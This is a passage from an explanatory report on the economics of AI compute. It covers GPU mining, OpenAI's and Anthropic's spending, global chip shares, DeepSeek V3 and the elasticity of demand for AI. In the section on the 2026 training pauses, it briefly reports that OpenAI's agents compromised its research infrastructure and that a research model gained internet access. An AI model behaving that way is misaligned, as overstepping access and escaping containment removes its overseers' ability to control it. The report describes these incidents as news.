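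The offence was a failure to disclose, and Nvidia clearly knew more than it told investors. But according to the order, the company also "could not track" when miners bought gaming cards, or which ones. Its staff had to estimate the total from assumptions, much as Peddie did from outside. Nvidia sorted its revenue by the market each product was designed for, so a gaming card counted as gaming revenue even if a miner bought it. A government that wanted to know how many gaming cards AI companies use would have the same problem. It would need records from distributors and large buyers, because the chip designer's accounts would not contain the answer.

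### The end of Ethereum mining

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which the network selects someone who has deposited ether as security to add the next batch of transactions. Participants need an ordinary computer and a lot of ether, and extra GPUs do not help. Income from mining Ethereum fell to zero that day.

Many miners tried other coins first. Kiffer and colleagues calculate that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power moved to other networks at the peak, and that 12% was still there more than five months later. These networks had much less money to share, so earnings for the same amount of computation fell by 87.7%. A fall of that size would cut the RTX 3080's earnings from $11.75 a day to $1.45, and electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $1.38.

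Miners' demand for new cards had faded before the switch, partly because ether had fallen again and partly because miners knew the switch was coming. In The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*, a dealer said used cards had been losing 3% to 4% of their value every week since early 2022, or at least a third in three months. Digital Trends' *GPU prices aren't just falling, they're absolutely crashing from the crypto fallout* cited figures showing that second-hand RTX 3080 prices had dropped by nearly half since late April. By October, there was little mining left for the limiter to restrict, and Nvidia's new drivers stopped applying it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reported.

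Gamers bought many of the old cards second-hand. The mining-only cards were harder to sell, and Xing estimates that miners threw away or resold hundreds of thousands of them. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, used their GPUs for AI and scientific computing, though Kiffer and colleagues note that both were reporting heavy losses at the time.

AI developers mainly wanted mining companies' electricity, buildings and experience of running thousands of GPUs. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner and now rents out data-centre chips, most of them made by Nvidia. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier. Its sites had more than 1.7 gigawatts of power in use, over five times the demand of the Colossus supercomputer in March 2025. Customers had signed contracts worth about $132.5 billion.

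CoreWeave is still losing money. In that quarter it earned $207 million from its operations but paid $846 million in net interest, and its net loss was $709 million. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) puts the company's debt at about $46.9 billion. Demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to raise its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. A mining company that moves into AI therefore depends on the price of computing much as it once depended on the price of ether, though its AI customers have signed contracts.

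### Why AI would be harder to limit

Ethereum mining was about as easy to recognise as a workload can be, because the network accepted only answers that came from its own published formula. A miner could not switch to a different calculation and still be paid. Games never used that formula, so slowing mining down did not affect gamers.

A limit of this kind still has to withstand owners who have physical access to the card and a financial reason to remove the restriction, and Nvidia's did not. The limit also has to cut earnings enough that the card no longer pays for itself, and it has to cover alternatives such as the older cards, the RTX 3090 and the AMD cards that miners could turn to in 2021. Ethereum mining stopped because the network no longer paid for it, and AI has no central formula that anyone could change to the same effect.

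AI work is also much harder than mining to tell apart from graphics. AI and graphics both consist largely of matrix multiplication, and developers can rearrange a neural network's calculations in many ways and still get a useful model. Games also use neural networks to sharpen images through DLSS, a feature Nvidia advertised when it announced the limiter. A driver that slowed every neural network would slow games too, and one that exempted games would have to tell DLSS from a small chatbot running on the same circuits.

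Scale is a better way to tell gaming from frontier AI training, since a game needs one card and a frontier training run needs thousands. Redesigning consumer chips to prevent AI training is therefore more likely to work by restricting the connections between chips than by recognising the arithmetic. A person could still run a small model on a single card.

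## OpenAI's computing budget

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but the final runs that produce released models take up only a small part of a frontier developer's compute budget. OpenAI is the best-documented example because it has given investors many figures and journalists have obtained others. It spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final training runs, and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

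### Where the money went in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. It combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. That gives $5 billion for research compute, including training, and $6.8 billion in total.

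The investor documents did not include the cost of final training runs, so Epoch AI estimated it model by model. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that the run took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run comes to 187 million chip-hours, or about $374 million. For the other models released between spring 2024 and March 2025, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted that into a cost. GPT-4o, for example, probably took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of spending on research compute.

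The share that went to final runs is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be a majority. If OpenAI spread its research bill over four years instead of two, research compute would be $7 billion and the share would fall to about 7%. If all three inputs for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, its final run alone would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would still account for only about a quarter.

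The total is somewhat uncertain because the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were still projections when OpenAI prepared the documents. Epoch AI considers the total plausible, since OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and made large losses. The total excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion of its research compute budget on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never released. Epoch AI later summarised the finding as "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", which slightly overstates the evidence, because Epoch AI calculated the amount by subtraction and cannot divide it among those uses.

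### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. They converted operations into dollars with this formula:

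- cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The estimate is based on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

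The sources also disagree about the period MiniMax's total covers. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the year to September 2025, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the last nine months of that period. If the shorter period is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and final runs made up a smaller share of its spending.

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next test, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

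Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on them. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu were right.

### Why research takes so much compute

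Developers test changes to a model or its training method on small models before trying them on larger ones. Many ideas fail, and some that work on a small model fail on a large one. A single test may use little computing power, but a company at the frontier runs a great many of them because nobody has yet published the results it needs.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, now let each researcher run more experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI linked the rise to its coding agents, but it also had far more compute than before, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

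The agents also need compute. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Inference presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but the growth is fast enough to matter. The agents' work belongs in the research budget, even though they run on inference.

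Developers also use inference for research when they generate synthetic data. A developer has an existing model generate problems, solutions or explanations, discards the bad ones, and trains a new model on the rest. If a large model generates the data for a smaller one, the smaller model's final training run can use little computing even though it depended on a lot of earlier computing.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, has become another large use of computing power. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and post-training then adapts it to particular kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time, which uses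 chips less efficiently than pre-training does. An attempt at a task such as repairing a program may take hundreds of steps before it can be scored.

### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller final run

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's better use of post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Researchers then developed methods for training models to reason through a problem before answering, which made extra post-training much more valuable.

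Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures. A developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments on a bigger, slower model and more high-quality tasks to train it on. Competitors were catching up, and Anthropic's models were already better at coding, so OpenAI had reason to release a smaller model sooner. A smaller model also costs less to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced the decision.

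Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI ran many experiments to find out how to make post-training work, and the cost of GPT-5's final training run does not include them. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison relies on outside estimates.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Tripling post-training adds only 2% to the bill when it costs $2 million out of $202 million, but nearly triples the bill once post-training makes up most of the run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

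### The cost of serving users

OpenAI's cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About half of the 2025 total, or roughly $8 billion, went to inference, up from $1.8 billion in 2024. Inference spending therefore grew to about four and a half times its 2024 level, while revenue grew to about three and a half times, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Inference spending seems to have grown faster than revenue, but the estimate of half is too rough to determine by how much.

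Part of the increase came from the number of users, which had reached around a billion by 2026. OpenAI uses computing power to answer each question, whether or not the user pays. Growing revenue also helps pay for more research computing.

Models also do more computing for each question than they used to. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every token requires another pass through the network. If it writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it generates ten times as many tokens as a model that answers at once. An agent uses even more tokens because it reads files, takes an action, reads the result and then chooses its next step. R&D World cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots. The range is wide because tasks can vary from booking a hotel to a week of programming.

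OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its spending. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), the company's total spending in 2025 was nearly three dollars for every dollar of revenue. About $19 billion of the $34 billion went to research and development, including staff as well as compute, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社, 2026). Investors make up the difference, and they put another $122 billion into the company early in 2026.

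### Gigawatts and plans to 2030

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 capacity is enough for about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips. Each GB200 is equal to 2.53 H100s, so the 480 GB200s provide as much computing power as about 1,210 H100s.

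Epoch AI used this method to estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills and the going rental price of chips, and got 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI internally forecast a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, Epoch AI calculates that capacity would have to multiply by 2.5 each year from its 2025 level.

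OpenAI's longer-term spending plan grew during 2026. In February, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported that the projection to 2030 had risen by a quarter, to $750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that same month. The two July figures may cover different periods or costs. If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and includes the $50 billion for 2026, OpenAI would have to spend an average of $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, more than ten times its 2025 bill.

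These totals are plans, which OpenAI can revise, so signed contracts are firmer evidence. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a data centre in Ohio for 20 years, with a $105 billion financing commitment from Nvidia. The site could eventually reach 8 gigawatts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) put the capacity at 10 gigawatts, perhaps because the owner also promised to build at least that much new power generation.

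Little has come out about OpenAI's accounts since October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, so it has not had to publish a prospectus. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* reports that on 5 November OpenAI promised to disclose the electricity and water use of each future campus it owns and operates. Since OpenAI rents nearly all its present capacity, these disclosures will reveal little about its current use.

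Some of the missing detail comes from OpenAI's suppliers and its audited accounts for 2025. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft. That is about as much as OpenAI's whole cloud bill, though the payments to Microsoft may include things other than compute.

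### Anthropic's budget

Anthropic spent less than OpenAI in 2025 but put a larger share into research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The inference figure comes from Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers. The underlying figures were company projections from December 2025, so they could be slightly wrong.

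The table compares compute spending in billions of dollars. The OpenAI figures for 2025 assume an even split of its cloud bill.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 21% |
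| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 5% |

Anthropic filed for its own stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and the filing gave outsiders better figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Serving customers took at most 27% of that, down from 44%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use of Claude took at least 66%.

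Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, and the company reported that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. Its spending on inference therefore understates demand, and the share for serving customers may not rise with revenue. Anthropic could have served more people by giving up some research, but it does not disclose how it decides between research and serving customers.

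Anthropic has also made long-term computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it would owe even if it did not use the capacity. MarketWatch later estimated $807 billion, which includes possible spending that Anthropic has not committed to. The total is redacted in the public version of the filing.

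### OpenAI's share of the world's compute

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but some had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were operating, and if it takes six, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million were therefore 11% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute.

This table gives Epoch AI's median estimates and 90% ranges for the five frontier developers with the most compute. The last two columns show each median divided by each of those two totals.

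| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
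| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably had less than half. That holds if installation takes about three months, but if it takes six, they would have had almost exactly half.

The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, yet Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the chips it rents from Amazon and Google. OpenAI may also have had an interest in how large Anthropic appeared to investors.

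OpenAI's own figure leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for Microsoft's customers. Including them could raise it by up to about a quarter. They belong in a measure of demand for OpenAI's models, but not in a measure of the computing power available for OpenAI's research, because OpenAI cannot switch them to that use.

### Who uses the rest

Advertising and recommendation systems use many of the remaining chips. Each time someone opens Instagram, which happens an enormous number of times a day, Meta's software predicts which posts and advertisements that person is most likely to respond to. The prediction models use the transformer, the same basic design as language models. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommendations and half to frontier AI. Meta has since shifted more towards frontier AI.

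Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Roughly half of it went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. The other half served DeepMind, Google's frontier AI lab, and internal systems such as recommendations. Outside Google, smaller AI companies train their own models, and many businesses run models whose weights anyone can download. Biology, robotics, and image and video generation also use AI compute.

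Frontier developers can grow by outbidding these users for chips. Cloud companies usually prefer customers who offer more money and longer contracts. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since January, and Epoch AI thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A university or startup that could barely afford its chips in January may have had to use fewer by the summer.

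Even a rival developer may find it more profitable to rent out its chips than to use them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total spending on compute in 2025. The chips that Meta and Google use for advertising may be harder to rent, because the two companies own them and would lose advertising revenue if they moved them to other work.

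Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share grows by a third every year, to 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a level that Epoch AI already expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

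### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Heath (2026) reported the pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August, the day OpenAI published its own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

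OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how its chip use changed in August. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because of early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

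Those percentages imply that, of every 100 GPUs in these workloads, about 25 had been used for Astra and 75 for other models. About 15 were taken off Astra and 13 were put to other work, so the total in use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers also told colleagues that they had found other uses for the chips. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, but in that week the restriction affected what OpenAI's chips were used for far more than how many were in use.

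OpenAI's purchases did not visibly fall after either pause. News of the 20-year Ohio lease came on 17 August, a day before OpenAI announced the first pause. In November, after the second pause had ended, OpenAI signed a six-year agreement with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 megawatts of capacity, which will use AMD chips, according to ServerNews (2026). The first part should be available in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

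This is weak evidence about how the pauses affected OpenAI's demand. Companies negotiate such deals for months, and OpenAI does not publish its purchases month by month, so a small or delayed reduction could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so it would probably have to keep paying for most of its chips during a two-week pause. That gives it a good reason to use them for other work.

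## DeepSeek and whether cheaper AI reduces demand

When OpenAI took chips off Astra in August 2026, its researchers soon found other work for them. More efficient training also frees chips, and developers can then buy fewer chips or train better models. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, reported training a model close to the frontier for less than $6 million. Investors expected developers to buy fewer chips, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in a day. Over the next two years, spending on data centres rose faster than before.

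### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which is about eight weeks of continuous use. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million.

The software developer Simon Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a similar amount of text in 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3 took. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. Most of the difference comes from the models' designs. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. V3 has 671 billion weights, but it divides most of them into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. As a result, it uses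 37 billion weights per token, about an eleventh as many as Llama.

The chip-hours reported for V3 are believable. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use, so V3, with 37 billion weights in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.788 million chip-hours, each H800 would have had to run at a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which a skilled team can achieve.

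The reported cost was probably only a small part of the total bill, according to Heise's *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek said that it had left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and relies on a hypothetical $2 price, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. If the final run took a tenth of research compute, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, the computing behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the public's reaction for the confusion about the cost, since DeepSeek had been open about what it left out.

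### Why Nvidia's shares fell

V3's training cost had been public for a month before share prices fell. It became widely known in January 2025 through R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%, which was the largest one-day loss of market value in any company's history, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% at TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines.

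Investors reasoned that American developers would copy DeepSeek's methods, need fewer chips for each model and order fewer from Nvidia. The week before, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, which now looked excessive. DeepSeek also charged only 27 cents per million input tokens for V3. If American developers had to match such prices, they might have less money to spend on chips.

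Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work was a perfect example of test-time scaling, which improves each answer by using more compute on it and so would require more chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited the Jevons paradox, the 160-year-old observation that using coal more efficiently increased the total amount of coal used.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Each unit of work now took less coal and cost less, so factory owners found many more uses for steam power.

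Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the demand for AI answers has the same elasticity, e, at every price. If the price falls by a factor of k, people buy k^e times as many answers and pay 1/k as much for each. Spending therefore changes by this factor:

- k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price.

| Elasticity (e) | Answers bought | Total spending |
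|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | half |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

If the price fell because each answer needs a tenth of the operations, the last column also gives the change in total compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, users ask for five times as many answers, each of which takes a tenth of the compute, so the total halves. If e is greater than 1, total use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox. Below 1, extra demand still cancels some of the saving, which in this example is 50% instead of 90%.

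With cheaper chips, unlike better algorithms, each answer still takes the same number of operations. Total operations therefore rise by a factor of k^e, even when e is 0.7 and spending falls.

The paradox often does not hold. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total use. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. In data centres, total energy use has risen despite large efficiency gains. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that their workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20% to 70%, which implies that energy per unit of work fell by about 60% to 70%.

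### The same model for less, or a better model for the same money

Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance by a factor of about three each year. The estimate is very uncertain and leaves out improvements in post-training. At that rate, V3's tenfold saving over Llama would correspond to about two years of progress, though Meta had deliberately chosen a simple, conventional design for Llama.

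A developer can use the gain to train the same model for a third of the cost, which lets poorer developers catch up and reduces demand for chips if nobody wants a better model. Or it can keep its budget of 10^25 FLOP and train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. Its demand for chips then stays the same, and may rise if the better model attracts more customers.

Epoch AI argues that the second choice will dominate and that efficiency will therefore raise spending. An algorithm that works at the largest scale makes a big training run a better investment because the developer can expect more from it. Epoch AI expects V3's main innovations to have this effect, including a way to store less data about the text the model has already read. It expects less of this effect from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, because distillation mostly spreads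 existing abilities.

Epoch AI's other reason is that AI can replace human labour. When AI gets cheaper, a company can give it more work and may spend more on it in total. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. If it is above 1, a fall in the price of AI raises the share of national income spent on it. While that share is small, this condition is nearly the same as e being above 1.

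The argument fails if people run out of valuable uses for more or better AI. This happened with computers in general. The cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. Spending then fell to about 0.6% of GDP by early 2025, even though computing kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that most customers already had what they needed, just as someone with a good phone has little use for a second.

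Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this pattern because wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. Businesses might spend much of that money on an AI that could do any job. But competition between AI suppliers could push the price of such work so low that businesses would spend only a fraction of what they now pay in wages.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, because more compute always allows a longer chain of thought or a wider search. That holds only for tasks where a better answer is worth paying for. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. It finds that translation users paid an average of 17 cents per million input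 tokens, while users working on search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. Most tokens came from models well below the frontier. Translation may already be close to the point where better models add little, while programmers still switch to each new model soon after its release.

### What happened to spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest builders of AI data centres. Their combined capital spending (on buildings and equipment) was about $250 billion in 2024 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). It rose by 64% in 2025, to $410 billion (Mint, *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*). In October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, a further rise of 76–80%.

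The companies had largely planned their 2025 budgets before the DeepSeek news, so the 2026 figures are a better test of whether cheaper AI reduces demand. After a year in which they could have adopted cheaper methods and cut their orders, the companies raised their combined plans from at least $640 billion in January 2026 to $720–745 billion in July. Microsoft reduced its plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 68% in the year after its shares fell.

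Some of the extra money paid for higher prices. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Meta raised its spending plan to as much as $145 billion partly because components had become more expensive. Mint describes shortages of memory, fibre-optic cable, electric power and land. The totals also include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. But customers had clearly not concluded that they needed less computing. In spring 2026, Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of signed contracts it had yet to fulfil, nearly double the amount three months earlier.

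### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in the two years to December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for input and moved between about $2 and $4 for output.

Both can be true because customers moved to better models. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers who switched got a more capable model at no extra cost per token. On an index of model ability that runs from 0 to 1, the typical token came from a model scoring 0.3 in January 2025 and 0.44 in December. Customers, like developers, used much of the efficiency gain to get better AI.

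The most capable models are still expensive. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, reports that customers paid about $35 per million tokens for GPT-5 Pro, compared with about 15 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes. According to Gartner, an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If a company switched from a chatbot to an agent while the price per token fell tenfold, each task could cost anywhere from half to three times as much as before. The company might accept the higher cost if the agent wrote and tested a whole program, while the chatbot only suggested a few lines.

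### Estimates of elasticity

Measuring the elasticity of demand for AI requires separating the effect of price from that of quality. *State of AI* compares models on OpenRouter and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so quality hides much of the effect of price. *State of AI* does not claim that the relationship it found is causal.

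Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.55 when they pool different models. Several cloud companies often sell the same open model at different prices, and comparing those companies raises the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred method, which also accounts for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, gives 1.11.

These estimates are too high for the market as a whole, because a seller that cuts its price can take customers from rivals and sell more even if nobody uses more AI. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely, though they leave open a stronger response over several years, as companies find new uses for AI. The estimate of 1.11 is also uncertain. Its 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a tenfold fall in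 price could halve spending or triple it.

Cloud computing is a rough comparison. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates for rented servers, which people use for many things besides AI. The table applies the spending formula to all these results.

| Source | Market | Elasticity | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models on OpenRouter | 0.05–0.07 | 0.11–0.12 times |
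| Demirer and colleagues | Different models on OpenRouter | 0.55 | 0.35 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same open model | 1.08–1.11 | 1.2–1.3 times |
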